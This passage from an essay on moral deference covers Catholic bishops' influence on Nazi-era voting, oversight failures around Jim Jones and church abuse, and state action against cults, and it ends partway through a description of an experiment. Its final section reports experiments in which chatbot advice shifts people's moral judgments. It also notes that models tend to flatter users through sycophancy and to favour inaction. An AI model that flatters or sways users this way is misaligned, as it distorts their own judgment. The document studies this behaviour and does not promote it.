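The gap between Protestants and Catholics is large, given that only 26 percent of all eligible voters chose the Nazis. According to the published article, Protestants outnumbered Catholics by 8 to 1 among Nazi voters but by only 2 to 1 in the population, so a Protestant was about four times as likely as a Catholic to vote Nazi.

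Step 4 would fail if the princes' choices had shaped the vote in some other way, for example by leaving Protestant areas with different institutions. Spenkuch and Tillmann calculated that their result would survive if such influences accounted for up to about 10 points of the Nazi vote. That is a generous margin, because the whole difference they were explaining was 12 to 17 points. They also compared villages within the same small county, where economic conditions were much the same, and found a similar gap.

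### Priests who contradicted their bishops

Catholics might have kept away from the Nazis for reasons unrelated to the bishops. They had their own clubs and unions, and many historians think this close-knit community protected them. Spenkuch and Tillmann tested the clergy's influence more directly, using the historian Kevin Spicer's list of 138 Catholic priests who had joined the Nazi Party or openly supported it.

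Catholics and Protestants voted much more alike in villages within ten kilometres of one of these priests than in other villages. The gap was at least 10 points smaller in the 2014 paper, and 32 to 41 percent smaller in the published article, as Spencer reports. In 1924 the gap had been as large near these priests as elsewhere, so the Catholics living near them had not always been unusually keen on the Nazis.

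This is the best evidence that the clergy mattered, because a general Catholic distaste for Nazism should not have depended on the local priest's opinions. It does not quite show that priests influenced their villagers, because the influence could have run the other way. A priest would have found it easier to say he had warmed to Hitler if his village had already done so after 1924.

Most of the other comparisons also suggest that the clergy had influence. The gap was 10 to 14 points smaller in cities, where priests knew less about what their parishioners were doing. It was also smaller in counties where few Catholics had voted for the Centre Party in 1920. It was no wider where almost everyone was Catholic, which is hard to explain if the Catholic community, rather than the clergy, protected people.

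However, the gap was no smaller where Catholics were less observant, and may even have been larger. Spenkuch and Tillmann use this to rule out piety as the explanation, but it is also a problem for their own explanation, because people who seldom went to Mass should have cared less about what the priest told them.

### Why the warnings failed against the Communists

The Church had discouraged Catholics from supporting left-wing groups, including the Communists, since at least 1921, but this had no visible effect. Catholics were just as likely as Protestants to vote Communist.

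Spenkuch and Tillmann explain the difference with a model. In it, all voters want a party close to their own views, but Catholics also suffer a penalty, such as guilt or their neighbours' disapproval, for voting for any party except the Centre. Despite its name, the Centre Party stood somewhat right of the middle.

Suppose the Communists stand at 0 on a scale from left to right, the Centre Party at 6 and the Nazis at 10. A voter's dissatisfaction with a party is the square of the voter's distance from it, and the penalty for deserting the Centre Party is 9.

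| Catholic voter's own position | Dissatisfaction with the nearest extreme party | Dissatisfaction with the Centre | Vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 (far right) | Nazis: 1 + 9 = 10 | 9 | Centre |
| 1 (far left) | Communists: 1 + 9 = 10 | 25 | Communist |

The same penalty deters the right-wing Catholic but not the left-wing one, who would have to move too far from his own position. A Protestant at 9 faces no penalty and votes for the Nazis.

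If the model is right, many of these Catholics never accepted the bishops' judgment. The man at 9 still prefers the Nazis but votes for the Centre because disobeying would feel worse, which is obedience rather than moral deference. Other Catholics may have believed that voting for Hitler was a sin because the bishops said so, and we can't tell the two groups apart from election results. But if Catholics in general had taken the clergy's word on politics, the warnings about Communism should have had some effect too, though Catholics on the far left may already have stopped trusting the clergy.

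The model also implies that a warning works best when people have an acceptable alternative. The bishops could ask a right-wing Catholic to settle for the Centre Party, but they had nothing similar to offer someone on the far left.

### When the bishops gave way

Hitler thought he could win over the Centre Party's supporters only if the curia, the Church's leadership in Rome, "abandoned" the party. On March 28, 1933, two months after he became chancellor, Bishop Bertram announced that the general prohibitions and warnings against Nazism were no longer necessary. Some historians think the bishops were clearing the way for the treaty that the Vatican signed with Germany that summer. Others think Hitler's promises to respect Catholic worship and schools were enough to persuade them.

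Spenkuch and Tillmann write in *Who voted (and didn't) for Hitler, and why?* that ordinary Catholics' resistance then broke down too. Before 1933, Catholics were heavily underrepresented among party members, and cities with many Catholics had, if anything, seen fewer attacks on Jews in the 1920s. Afterwards, Catholics were somewhat more likely than Protestants to write letters to the antisemitic newspaper *Der Stürmer*. Cities with more Catholics also saw more attacks on synagogues in November 1938 and more deportations of Jews.

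The 2014 paper calls this evidence only "suggestive", which seems right. By then the Nazis controlled the police, and people who had stayed away from the party had the most reason to show loyalty. The religious gap had also begun to narrow in the election of early March 1933, before the bishops changed their position.

Even so, a Catholic who understood for himself why Nazism was wrong would have had the same reasons in April 1933, after the bishops' reversal, as in February. A population of such people would probably have remained more resistant than their Protestant neighbours, and there is no sign that Catholics did. Many of them may have resisted earlier simply because they deferred to the bishops. The bishops had been right about Hitler, but a voter who relied entirely on their judgement had no defence left when they withdrew their opposition.

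### Was it the Church or the faith?

Perhaps Catholics resisted because Christianity meant more to them, whatever their bishops said. Becker and Voth (2023), in *From the Death of God to the Rise of Hitler*, argued that Nazism offered a substitute religion, complete with martyrs, sacred flags and a redeemer. They expected it to appeal most where people's Christianity was "shallow". To measure this, they combined three things:

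- how many local men had first names that also appear on medieval churches, taken from the casualty lists of the First World War
- whether people believed in clairvoyants, according to a folklore survey of the 1930s
- how many of the area's notable people had religious occupations.

The Nazis won 39 percent of the vote in the average county in July 1932. In counties where Christianity was one standard deviation shallower than average, they won about 44 percent, or just under 43 percent after controlling for occupation, population density and province.

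In 2023 Becker and Voth claimed that shallow Christianity had caused the extra support. They relied on each county's distance from medieval monasteries and pagan shrines, which had influenced how deeply Christianity took root. In an April 2026 revision, they present the link only as a correlation, because whatever brought Christianity to a place early probably affected much else about it.

A harder problem is that the areas with shallow Christianity were largely Protestant. When Becker and Voth compare counties with the same share of Protestants, the link between shallow Christianity and Nazi support disappears. Their estimates for every election and for party membership turn negative, mostly by small amounts, although their text describes most of them as positive. They object to this comparison because they think shallow Christianity helped to make these areas Protestant. They may be right,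 but then it is very hard to tell from county results whether people supported the Nazis because their faith was shallow or just because no bishop had told them not to vote for Hitler.

Their evidence on individuals is more helpful. Within the same county, Nazi Party members were less likely than non-members to have Christian first names. Some of this difference may again reflect the religious divide, if Catholic parents were fonder of saints' names. That explanation does not work for Italy. Almost everyone there was Catholic, yet the Fascists still did better where Christian names were rarer.

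Faith and authority probably worked together, since the threat of losing communion frightens only people who want it. However, if deep faith had been the main protection, Catholics should have gone on resisting after the bishops' statement of March 1933, because a statement would not have ended their faith. The evidence from those years is thin, but it fits better with the bishops' influence having been the main protection.

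### Minority churches that hid Jews

Braun (2019), in *Protectors of Pluralism*, found that whether a church stood up to persecution depended less on its doctrine than on whether it was in the local minority. He mapped where Jews in the Netherlands and Belgium evaded deportation during the Holocaust. Protestants were more likely to rescue Jews in Catholic regions, and Catholics in Protestant ones.

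*Review of Robert Braun, Protectors of Pluralism* (Carter-Chand, 2021) recounts Braun's example of two similar Dutch towns where Catholic teaching was the same. In Almelo, the local Catholic church helped Jews hide, and 42 percent of the town's Jews survived the war. In nearby Borne, the Catholic churches did not take part in rescue, and only 22 percent of Jews escaped deportation.

Braun argues that members of a minority church are quicker to sympathise with another group under attack because their own church can never dominate, so its safety depends on a society that tolerates differences. They also tend to be committed and rather isolated, which helps them keep a secret. Isolation may matter as much as being a minority. In a mostly Catholic part of Belgium, a Catholic chaplain ran a successful rescue by hiding Jews with farmers in remote places.

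A church in a weak position does not always resist. Carter-Chand points out that most Christian minorities in Nazi Germany responded to their vulnerability by siding with the state. Braun allows for this by excluding minorities closely aligned with the persecutors from his theory. This exception makes the theory harder to use for prediction, because a threatened church might either defend other victims or try to protect itself by cooperating with the persecutors. Germany's Catholics were also a minority, and their bishops first opposed Hitler and then came to terms with him.

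### Clubs that helped the Nazis recruit

Belonging to many different groups is not enough to protect people. *Bowling for Fascism* (Satyanath, Voigtländer and Voth, 2017) found that, across 229 German towns and cities, people joined the Nazi Party at least 15 percent faster where the number of clubs per head was one standard deviation higher.

Satyanath and colleagues counted 22,127 clubs in city directories from the 1920s, including choirs, gymnastics clubs and animal breeders' associations. Peaceful clubs predicted Nazi Party membership about as well as military ones did, so militaristic towns alone don't explain the result. Towns with many clubs may have differed in other ways, and comparing only towns in the same state cuts the estimated link between clubs and party membership by about half. But the link remains significant, and the number of clubs a town had in the 1860s also predicts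 how fast its people later joined the party.

Clubs seem to have helped the Nazi Party recruit because members met Nazis they already had reason to like. Emil Wissner, a salesman in Marburg, belonged to two gymnastics clubs and an employees' association when he joined the party in 1929, and he used his position in them to win many new members. Another man had thought of the Nazis as criminals until he learned that a calm, quiet colleague he admired was one of their local leaders. He had good reason to trust his colleague's manners, but he could learn very little about the party from them.

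The finding is compatible with the evidence on Catholic voters, because people can belong to many associations without having many independent authorities to guide them. Satyanath and colleagues did not count political and religious associations, which were the most likely to tell members how to vote. Other clubs, such as choirs, normally took no position on Hitler. Someone who belonged to several of these clubs could meet Nazi recruiters at any of them, and may have had nobody with the standing to warn him against joining the party.

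The same people also ran several clubs. In one part of small-town Bavaria, the Nazis won over two respected men who were active in the fire brigade, the gymnastics club and the theatre club, which gave the party a way into all three. But clubs made no significant difference in Prussia or in other German states with stable governments.

### When a second authority helps

A rival authority can protect followers only if it is independent of the leader and of the other authorities those followers listen to. Suppose each of five advisers has a 30 percent chance of noticing that a leader's demand is wrong. If they judge separately, the chance that at least one will object is 83 percent. If four of them take their opinion from the fifth, the chance is 30 percent, the same as with one adviser.

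A hierarchy such as the Catholic Church is a mixed case. The Church was independent of the Nazis and could give millions of people the same warning at once. But because most priests followed their bishops, the bishops could also withdraw that warning everywhere. Several smaller churches would have been less powerful but harder to silence with a single agreement.

The rival also has to disagree with the leader about the issue at stake and say so. Protestant pastors had the standing to oppose Hitler in 1932, but their church stayed neutral, so their parishioners got no official warning. The same follower also has to trust both the leader and the rival. In what Nguyen calls an echo chamber, followers don't trust outsiders, so they aren't protected however many outsiders object.

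Even when a follower trusts two authorities who disagree, they may not follow the better one. The pro-Nazi priests, for example, were rival authorities, and the bishops they contradicted were right. Disagreement helps most if it makes people think about the question for themselves. If they only switch guides, whether they end up better off depends on which guide they choose.

Researchers could get better evidence on the priests by finding parishes where the old priest died or retired between 1928 and 1932 and comparing the vote before and after his successor arrived. If Catholics moved towards the Nazis only after a sympathetic priest replaced a hostile one, the priest was probably leading them, but if they had started moving earlier, he was more likely following them.

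Researchers could test whether independence matters by comparing towns that had equally many clubs but differed in how often the same people ran several of them. If it does, the Nazis should have recruited more slowly where each club had its own leaders, provided some of those leaders were willing to speak against the party.

Trust is easier to study in an active movement. Researchers could ask members which outsiders they would believe on a moral question, then wait for the leader to demand something controversial. If members who trusted an outsider refused more often than other members only when that outsider objected, that would suggest the objection protected them. If they refused just as often when the outsider kept quiet, they were probably more independent to begin with.

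## Do accountable institutions protect followers?

Germany's Catholic bishops could warn people against Hitler, but they had no power over him. Some moral leaders do answer to an institution that can investigate them or remove them from their position. In principle, this protects even followers who never doubt the leader. Jim Jones answered to such an institution, at least on paper. He was an ordained minister of the Christian Church (Disciples of Christ), an American Protestant denomination with 1.3 million members, and his Peoples Temple was one of its congregations in good standing.

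### What the Disciples could do about Jim Jones

The Disciples grew out of a revolt against Presbyterian church government on the American frontier, and their founders distrusted any human authority above the congregation. In *Denominational Polity from a Disciples Perspective*, Hamm (2024), who once led the denomination, admits that the founders worried much less about authority inside the congregation. Hamm thinks they partly replaced the tyranny they feared with "a tyranny of the local".

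The Disciples also had no creed beyond the belief that Jesus is the Christ. Karen Stroup, a Disciples minister, points out in *Could It Happen Again?* that a minister could therefore preach every Sunday that he was God, as long as his congregation agreed, and nobody outside it had the authority to intervene. According to Christianity Today's *Teen-Age Preacher* (1978), Jeannie Mills, who left the Temple in 1975, believed Jones had joined the Disciples because he wanted an organisation that would leave him alone.

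The denomination's best chance to stop Jones came in 1964, when a committee examined him for ordination. One member, John Harms, told Christianity Today after the deaths that he had been uneasy about Jones's lack of seminary training and had not favoured the decision, though he had never heard Jones preach. Stroup, working from the denomination's archives, writes that Jones greatly impressed the examiners and that nobody objected. Perhaps Harms kept his doubts to himself. The denomination's *Theological Foundations and Policies and Criteria for the Ordering of Ministry* (2009) records that the Disciples' convention recommended a seminary degree before ordination that same year, but the recommendation did not bind the committee.

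Complaints about Jim Jones began early. In September 1970 David Conn, a former member of a Disciples congregation near San Francisco, wrote to Elizabeth Kratz, the president of the region. He had already told her over lunch about faked healings and mistreated children. Jones often exhibited "tumors" that he said had come out of people he healed, so Conn suggested that a doctor attend a service and ask for one to test in a laboratory. Kratz answered a month later that she had no evidence on which to act, or even to talk to Jones. Litke (1980) quotes both letters in *The Downfall of Jim Jones*. He was Conn's friend and is plainly on his side, but the letters themselves show that Kratz treated the lack of evidence as a reason to wait, although Conn had just proposed an easy way to get some.

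In 1972 the San Francisco Examiner planned eight articles on the Temple but dropped the series after four, when more than 100 of Jones's followers picketed its offices. The reporter, Lester Kinsolving, also pressed the Disciples to disavow Jones. In March 1973 the Temple's trustees wrote to Disciples pastors to thank them for their "warm Christian fellowship" (*1973 Temple Letter to Disciples of Christ Denomination*).

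The regional headquarters eventually set up a committee to review the allegations. Mills said the committee had received documents that included an affidavit from several former members. Its chairman, Scott Lathrup, said it was the defectors' word against the members'. The committee never finished its review because Jones had left for Guyana and it could not confront him. Afterwards the denomination's president, Kenneth Teegarden, explained that the bylaws gave it no way to expel a congregation.

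The bylaws explain why the Disciples didn't expel the Temple, but not why officials kept praising it. Stroup writes that the region was proud of the Temple's work with poor and addicted people and featured it in newsletters. Tyrrell (2023) likewise concludes in *Strange Bedfellows* that leaders ignored warning signs in the early 1970s while often presenting the Temple as a model church. The bylaws didn't prevent officials from sending a doctor to a healing service or passing the reports about children to the police.

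It is less clear that expulsion would have saved anyone. Jones would have lost some of the respectability he used to impress politicians and recruits, but kept his congregation. An investigation in 1970 might have done more good, because most of the people who died had not yet moved to Guyana.

### What the Disciples changed

Teegarden promised a proposal for removing congregations, but the denomination's administrative committee decided against it in early 1979. Christianity Today's *News from the North American Scene* (1979) reported that the committee did not want to start "policing congregations". The committee recommended that regional officials visit every church once a year and that pastors file annual reports on their work. According to Teegarden's handwritten notes, which Stroup consulted, the leadership also decided to examine candidates for the ministry more rigorously.

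Jones could easily have deceived annual visitors. He gave visiting politicians staged tours on which members posed as cured heroin addicts, and he could have misled just as easily in a report he wrote himself. Stricter examination might have kept him out in 1964, but it can't stop a minister who becomes dangerous after ordination.

The central weakness remained in 2024. Hamm writes that a regional minister can intervene in a troubled congregation only if its lay leaders agree. In Peoples Temple, that would have meant asking Jones's most devoted followers for permission to investigate him.

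The denomination now has a proper complaints procedure for some ministers. The General Commission on Ministry's *Policy and Procedures for Responding to Clergy Misconduct* (2026) lets anyone submit a signed complaint. Two investigators must meet the complainant within 30 days, and penalties can include permanent loss of standing as a minister. If the victim is a minor, officials must report the case to the secular authorities immediately. Conn had nothing like this, but the policy applies to regional ministers, missionaries, military chaplains and the denomination's own staff, and leaves ordinary pastors like Jones to regional committees. Church officers also receive the complaints, appoint the investigators and store the files.

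Stroup thinks that in a church with bishops, somebody would at least have had the authority to investigate Jones. That is true, but bishops have often not used that authority.

### Counting abuse in the Catholic Church

In the established churches, a priest's authority comes largely from his office rather than a founder's charisma, so superiors can discipline him without disowning the faith. Many priests nevertheless abused children for years without losing their posts. Two national inquiries tried to find out how many, but their investigators had very different access to evidence.

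In the United States, the bishops' conference paid researchers at John Jay College of Criminal Justice to count the accusations made since 1950. The dioceses filled in surveys from their own files. The researchers never learned the names of the accused priests or of their dioceses, according to BishopAccountability.org's summary of the study, Terry (2004), *The Nature and Scope of the Problem of Sexual Abuse of Minors*. The 195 dioceses that took part had 98 percent of the country's diocesan priests, according to the Diocese of Brooklyn's *John Jay College Reports on the Sexual Abuse of Minors*, but the researchers could count only what each diocese had written down, kept and chosen to report.

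The French bishops set up an independent commission, CIASE, under Jean-Marc Sauvé, who had been one of the country's most senior officials. Unlike the American researchers, it had access to church archives, as *What the French abuse report says* (2021) notes. It also used court, police and press archives and ran a hotline that received 6,500 calls, according to PBS's *330,000 children victims of church sex abuse, French report finds*. France's national medical research institute surveyed 28,010 adults from the general population, according to Hindu Times Canada's *Church abused over 200,000 children between 1950-2020* (2021).

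The American figures below come from Baptist News Global's *Catholic panel finds 10,000 abuse claims, blames bishops* (2004), and the French figures from a Religion Clause post (2021) on the commission's report. The percentages and the last row come from dividing these figures.

| | United States, 1950–2002 | France, 1950–2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Clergy who served | 109,694 | 115,000 |
| Accused or estimated abusers | 4,392 (4.0%) | 2,900 to 3,200 (2.5–2.8%) |
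| Children abused by clergy | 10,667 claims | 216,000 estimated |
| Children per abuser | 2.4 | about 70 |

The two churches had similar numbers of clergy, so it is hard to believe that French priests abused twenty times as many children. Most of the gap probably comes from how researchers counted victims. The American researchers counted people whose complaints had reached a diocese and stayed in its files, while the French survey could include people who had never reported their abuse to the Church.

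The French estimate of 216,000 victims is about 0.4 percent of the country's roughly 50 million adults. That corresponds to only about 120 people in the sample, so a few dozen mistaken answers would change the total a great deal. An average of 70 victims per abuser also looks too high. Either the survey overstated the number of victims or the commission missed many abusers, and Sauvé said that the commission's count of abusers was probably too low. But even a quarter of the estimate would be five times the number of American claims.

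### How churches concealed abuse

The American bishops had also created a lay National Review Board to oversee the John Jay study and examine the causes of the crisis. Robert Bennett, who led the board's research, said that many bishops had "put their head in the sand" and had not shared what they knew with others in the church (Bangor Daily News). A parish could therefore receive a priest without learning why he had left his last one. The board also criticised the Archdiocese of Los Angeles for its cardinal's lack of cooperation with prosecutors (*Data bite*, The Christian Century, 2004). In France, CIASE found that church authorities had repeatedly silenced victims and failed to report or discipline abusive clergy (Breeden, *French Report Casts New Light on Sexual Abuse in Catholic Church*, 2021).

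Keith Makin's 2024 review for the Church of England gives the clearest account of how concealment works, because it follows a single abuser, John Smyth. Smyth, a lawyer who volunteered at Christian summer camps, abused about 30 boys and young men in Britain and 85 in Africa over five decades, as Melley (2024) reports in *Report finds Church of England covered up ‘horrific’ abuse at summer camps*.

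In 1982 a small group of people received a written report on Smyth's abuse. Makin concluded that they took part in "an active cover-up". Winchester College, which some of the victims attended, also learned of the allegations, but its headmaster only asked Smyth to stay away from the school and its pupils. Neither the school nor the trust involved told the police. Smyth moved to Zimbabwe and then to South Africa. The Church of England knew about him "at the highest level" from July 2013, according to *C of E covered up attacks by serial abuser John Smyth, review finds*, yet he died in 2018 without facing trial for the abuse in England.

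Smyth was a Reader, a licensed lay minister, rather than a priest. Church Times' *‘Prolific, brutal and horrific’* (2024) reports that "powerful evangelical clergy" covered up for him. Davies (2024) recounts in *Conservative Evangelicals reckon with legacy of Smyth’s abuse and its cover up* that Makin suggested they acted partly to protect the reputation of conservative Evangelicalism. So a group of people who trust each other and have something to protect can conceal abuse without a strict hierarchy like the Catholic one.

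By 2013 the problem was different. In a statement quoted by the law firm Pinsent Masons, Justin Welby, then Archbishop of Canterbury, said that he had been told the police knew and had wrongly believed that "an appropriate resolution would follow". He has since disputed some of Makin's findings, according to Christian Today's *Church of England releases final report on Makin Review*. If his statement is accurate, a man at the top of an institution with many procedures did nothing effective because he assumed that somebody else was dealing with it.

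### Did abuse fall after the reforms?

The American bishops adopted their main reforms, including the lay review board, in 2002. Most of the abuse that Americans have reported dates from the 1960s to the 1980s, but victims often wait decades to tell anyone, and some of Smyth's victims stayed silent for more than 40 years. The dates of the reported abuse therefore don't necessarily mean that the problem was nearly over before the reforms began.

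Delays in reporting can make abuse seem to have declined when it has not. Suppose priests abuse 100 children every year. If 60 percent of victims come forward within 30 years but only 10 percent within five, an inquiry in 2004 will find 60 victims from 1974 and 10 from 1999, and abuse will seem to have fallen by more than 80 percent.

A population survey partly avoids this problem because it also reaches people who have never complained. According to the National Catholic Register's *New Report Finds 330,000 Children Abused in French Catholic Church*, Sauvé said that abuse in France declined until the early 1990s and then stopped declining. He also said that the Church showed victims cruel indifference until the early 2000s. If both statements are right, most of the decline came before the Church took victims seriously, so internal reform cannot have caused it. The number of priests in France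 fell over those years, which probably explains some of the decline, though Sauvé said that abuse also declined in relative terms.

None of this shows that the later reforms failed, since they may have removed abusers sooner or prevented a new rise. A fair test would be to ask successive generations, at the same age, whether a priest had abused them. Americans born in the year of the bishops' reforms will not turn 30 until 2032, so a good answer will take years.

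### What states have done

France has made the manipulation of followers a crime in itself. The About-Picard law of June 2001 followed the murders and suicides of members of the Order of the Solar Temple in the 1990s. The law makes it an offence to exploit someone in a state of "psychological subjection" and so lead them to do something that seriously harms them. Courts can also dissolve an organisation after certain convictions. In May 2024 parliament added a separate offence of putting or keeping someone in such a state, through serious or repeated pressure or techniques likely to impair their judgment. Prosecutors must still prove serious harm, but this can now be harm to the victim's health. The 2024 law also makes it an offence in some circumstances to urge people to abandon medical treatment.

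One objection is that fasting, night-long prayer and confession could count as techniques that impair judgment. In 1988, a California judge made much the same complaint about theories of coercive persuasion. The requirement of serious harm partly answers this objection, since it protects a monastery whose members are tired but well. It is still difficult to prove that someone acted because of pressure rather than conviction.

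Japan has acted against an entire organisation. In 2022 a man with a grudge against the Unification Church shot dead the former prime minister Shinzo Abe, and the church's ties to ruling-party politicians became a scandal. In March 2026 the Tokyo High Court ordered the church dissolved for improper fundraising. The church appealed, arguing that the order violated the constitutional freedom of religion, as the Thai news site RYT9 reports in *ศาลฎีกาญี่ปุ่นยืนคำสั่งยุบ "โบสถ์แห่งความสามัคคี"* ("Japan's Supreme Court upholds order to dissolve the 'Unification Church'").

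The Supreme Court dismissed the appeal on June 22, 2026, which made the order final. The presiding judge, Eriko Watanabe, considered the spiritual and religious effect on believers but held that dissolution was necessary and unavoidable. According to the Kobe Shimbun's *旧統一教会の解散命令確定* (2026), the church is still being liquidated to repay people who made very large donations. The Taiwanese broadcaster SET News puts the number of victims at more than 1,500 in *高額捐款受害逾1500人* (2026).

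Dissolution, which Aum Shinrikyo also underwent in 1996, takes away a religious corporation's legal status and tax advantages, but believers may still meet and worship. The main reply to the religious-freedom objection is that believers keep this freedom and that the judges ruled on the church's fundraising, not its teachings. The judges also found that nothing short of dissolution would be effective, as the Seoul Shinmun reports in *日 대법원, 옛 통일교 해산명령 확정* (2026).

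The reply is good but incomplete, because members who gave willingly and deceived nobody may lose the buildings they worship in. Kukathas's worry about powerful states also applies, because a less careful court could use the same power against an unpopular faith. Japan's case is easier to defend than most because the courts found an organised practice that had lasted many years.

The order may not protect the remaining followers much, because a court that takes a corporation's assets still can't make members stop giving money to a leader they revere. *“참어머님 해방 위해 정성”* (Kim, 2026) reports that the church was still guiding Japanese members to donate in August 2026. The headline quotes an appeal for devotion to free the "True Mother", the church's title for Moon's widow.

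### Which features seem to matter

These cases give only a limited idea of what Buchanan's better institutions would need, because people hold inquiries mainly where oversight has failed, not where a regional official quietly removed a bad minister in time. Stroup notes that no other Disciples congregation ended as Peoples Temple did, which could mean that oversight usually works or that men like Jones are rare.

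Power to remove the leader seems necessary, since without it he can be free to ignore the findings of even a thorough investigation. But it is clearly not enough. Catholic bishops had that power over their priests, but they also had reasons not to use it, because removing a priest could expose both the scandal and the bishops' own earlier decisions.

It therefore matters who receives complaints. Conn complained to an official whose region was proud of the Temple, and the men who read the 1982 report on Smyth belonged to the movement he could have disgraced. Makin called for safeguarding that is "governed independently", in a statement published in the Diocese of Sheffield's *Independent review into Church's handling of Smyth case published*. The Church of England has accepted all 27 of his recommendations, according to Thinking Anglicans' *Final report published on response to Makin recommendations*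 (2026), but that does not settle whether it will give up enough control to satisfy the one about independence.

Open records help because they do not depend on a victim having the courage to speak. Peoples Temple acquired thirty properties between 1968 and 1976, and an outside auditor who saw members signing over their homes would have had firmer evidence than a defector's word. The French and American inquiries suggest that a church's own files can leave out a great deal.

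Outside investigators are the hardest feature to replace. When Makin's review appeared, some senior figures in the Church of England had known about Smyth for eleven years, and Welby resigned within a week. But the churches had commissioned Makin, CIASE and the John Jay researchers, so an inquiry can be useful even when the institution pays for it. Access to the files and freedom to publish seem to matter more than who funds it.

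External accountability usually comes late. Japan's government moved against the Unification Church only after an assassination, and France passed its first anti-cult law after dozens of deaths. Outsiders seldom know where to look until someone inside tells them, so internal complaints and external investigation work best together. The followers of a founder like Asahara have no internal channel for complaints, because nobody in the group ranks above him. They depend entirely on journalists, police and courts, and the police did not begin raiding Aum's buildings until two days after the sarin attack.

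## How people take moral advice from AI systems

AI advisers are chatbots and other AI systems that people ask what is right or what to do. The evidence on them is better in some ways than the evidence on leaders, because researchers can randomly assign people to receive different advice, or advice with or without reasons, which they can't do with followers of a leader such as Shoko Asahara. But most of the experiments used invented dilemmas, and many used models that companies have since replaced.

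### Advice with and without reasons

In *ChatGPT's advice drives moral judgments with or without justification*, Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl (2025) gave 1,269 people a classic dilemma in which a runaway tram will kill five people unless someone pushes a stranger off a bridge into its path. Before answering, participants read advice for or against pushing him. Some saw an argument for the recommendation, and others saw only the recommendation. The same advice was attributed to ChatGPT for some participants and to a "moral advisor" for others. The table gives the share who then thought it right to push the stranger.

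| Source and form of the advice | Advised to push | Advised not to push |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, with an argument | 70% | 27% |
| ChatGPT, recommendation only | 77% | 23% |
| Moral adviser, with an argument | 75% | 18% |
| Moral adviser, recommendation only | 78% | 19% |

Whether the advice was for or against pushing the stranger made a difference of 43 to 59 percentage points. Neither the argument nor the source had a significant effect. Everyone received advice, so the table can't show how much each recommendation changed people's views. But most people in other studies say that pushing the stranger is wrong, which suggests that the advice to push him changed many minds. The researchers counted only participants who could later say who had advised them and what the advice was. This excluded the least attentive people and may make the advice look more powerful than it was.

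Krügel and colleagues think a moral dilemma is so uncomfortable that people welcome any way out of it. They also suspect that people justify their choice afterwards. Participants who followed ChatGPT's advice rated its moral authority lower than others rated the moral adviser's, but they found the identically worded advice more plausible. The explanation is reasonable, but to test it the researchers would have needed to compare the dilemma with an easier question.

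In *People defer to AI moral advice, but not blindly*, Landes, Francis and Everett (2026) used realistic problems that people might take to a chatbot. In one, someone has agreed to sell an old laptop to an uncle for $200 and then finds that it would fetch $300 online. Participants marked their answers on a 100-point scale from selfish to altruistic. In the first of three British studies, 189 people read advice written by GPT-4o, a model from 2024. Those who read selfish advice answered about 13 points more selfishly than those who read altruistic advice. The effect was much the same when the researchers said that a philosopher with a doctorate had written the advice, although participants rated the philosopher as more reliable than the AI system.

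The second study tested whether an adviser's record matters. The researchers asked 490 people about a dilemma, had them try out a system called AdviceAI, then showed them its recommendation on the dilemma and asked again. During the trial, AdviceAI gave about half of them useless advice. It told one person with lazy teammates to try daily interpretive dance and to buy several kinds of potted plant. People rated this version far lower, but its recommendation influenced them just as much.

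Answers in that study moved by an average of 18.5 points in either direction, and part of that movement is probably ordinary inconsistency. Among people who had earlier received good advice, selfish recommendations moved the average answer about 18 points in the intended direction, and altruistic ones moved it about 6.

In the third study, AdviceAI recommended the selfish option to all 663 participants. One group also got sensible reasons, another got only a restatement of the problem, and a third got absurd reasons, such as that laptops can become sentient and feel underappreciated. The recommendation without reasons moved people about 7 points towards the selfish option, while absurd reasons moved them about 7 points away from it. Sensible reasons were not significantly more persuasive than no reasons. Landes and colleagues conclude that people judge each answer separately and defer to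 it if it seems good enough.

This is close to a direct test of moral deference, but it leaves some room for doubt. Judging by the reported averages, good reasons moved people by about 10 points rather than 7, and the study may have been too small to detect a difference of that size. The version without reasons also reminded people that the laptop could fetch $300, which is the main reason for selling it online, so some participants may have weighed that reason for themselves. The researchers had not predicted that absurd reasons would backfire, so that result needs repeating, but it suggests that people were paying attention to what they read.

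### Does the influence last?

A judgment that shifts during a short survey may shift back the next day. Lyu, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Morally Programmed LLMs Reshape Human Morality*, followed people for longer. They built two chatbots on GPT-4o. One argued from moral rules against causing harm, and the other from whatever would bring the greatest overall benefit. The experiment had three stages:

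1. 124 people judged 20 moral dilemmas on their own.
2. A week later, they discussed the same dilemmas with one of the two chatbots and judged each one again.
3. Two weeks after that, they judged the dilemmas once more without a chatbot.

Each dilemma involves a harmful act, which does more good than harm in only half of them. Someone who rejects the act in every dilemma is following a rule, whereas someone who accepts it only when it does more good than harm is weighing consequences. The researchers compared each person's answers across the two halves to score the two tendencies separately.

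Right after the discussions, people who had talked to the rule-based chatbot scored 0.90 standard deviations higher on following rules than the other group. Those who had talked to the consequence-based chatbot scored 0.98 higher on weighing consequences. If scores follow a bell curve, a gap of 0.90 means the average person in the higher-scoring group scored above about 82 percent of the other group. Two weeks later the gaps were 0.53 and 0.73.

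Lyu and colleagues call this a slight decay, though the first gap had shrunk by about two-fifths. They infer that participants had internalised the chatbots' arguments, but participants judged the same 20 dilemmas every time, so some may have remembered their earlier answers. New dilemmas in the last stage would have tested this inference better. Even so, a chatbot's influence on these answers clearly outlasted the conversation.

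A second experiment, with 274 Americans, added a control group that used no chatbot, and the immediate shifts were similar. The researchers then asked about 11 proposed policies, including abortion rights, mandatory vaccination and the death penalty. The rule-based chatbot made people more attached to rules, and people more attached to rules were less willing to vote for any of the 11. The researchers had expected this reluctance because approving a new policy can feel like taking part in any harm it does, while leaving things alone does not. The other chatbot had no such indirect effect. Because the researchers randomly assigned people to chatbots but not to levels of attachment to rules, the link between that attachment and voting is less certain than the shift in moral outlook.

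Companies don't normally build chatbots to argue from one moral theory, but ordinary models may still lean in one direction. *New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice* (Dolan, 2025) describes a study in which several models of the time consistently favoured inaction. They also answered "no" more often than "yes" when the situation was logically the same. If current models have a similar bias, many people could be getting advice that is skewed in the same direction.

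### Advisers that agree with the person asking

In all these experiments, the researchers chose which side the advice took. In ordinary use, a chatbot's answer also depends on what the user says, so it often agrees with or flatters the user at the expense of accuracy, a tendency called sycophancy.

In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (November 2026), Maier, Wong and colleagues ran a more realistic test. Participants could win £97 in a lottery and had to decide in advance how much of it to give to a malaria charity. Some first discussed the decision in a live chat with either ChatGPT-5.5 or another participant, while others decided without a discussion. The final sample was 572 people, including the human advisers.

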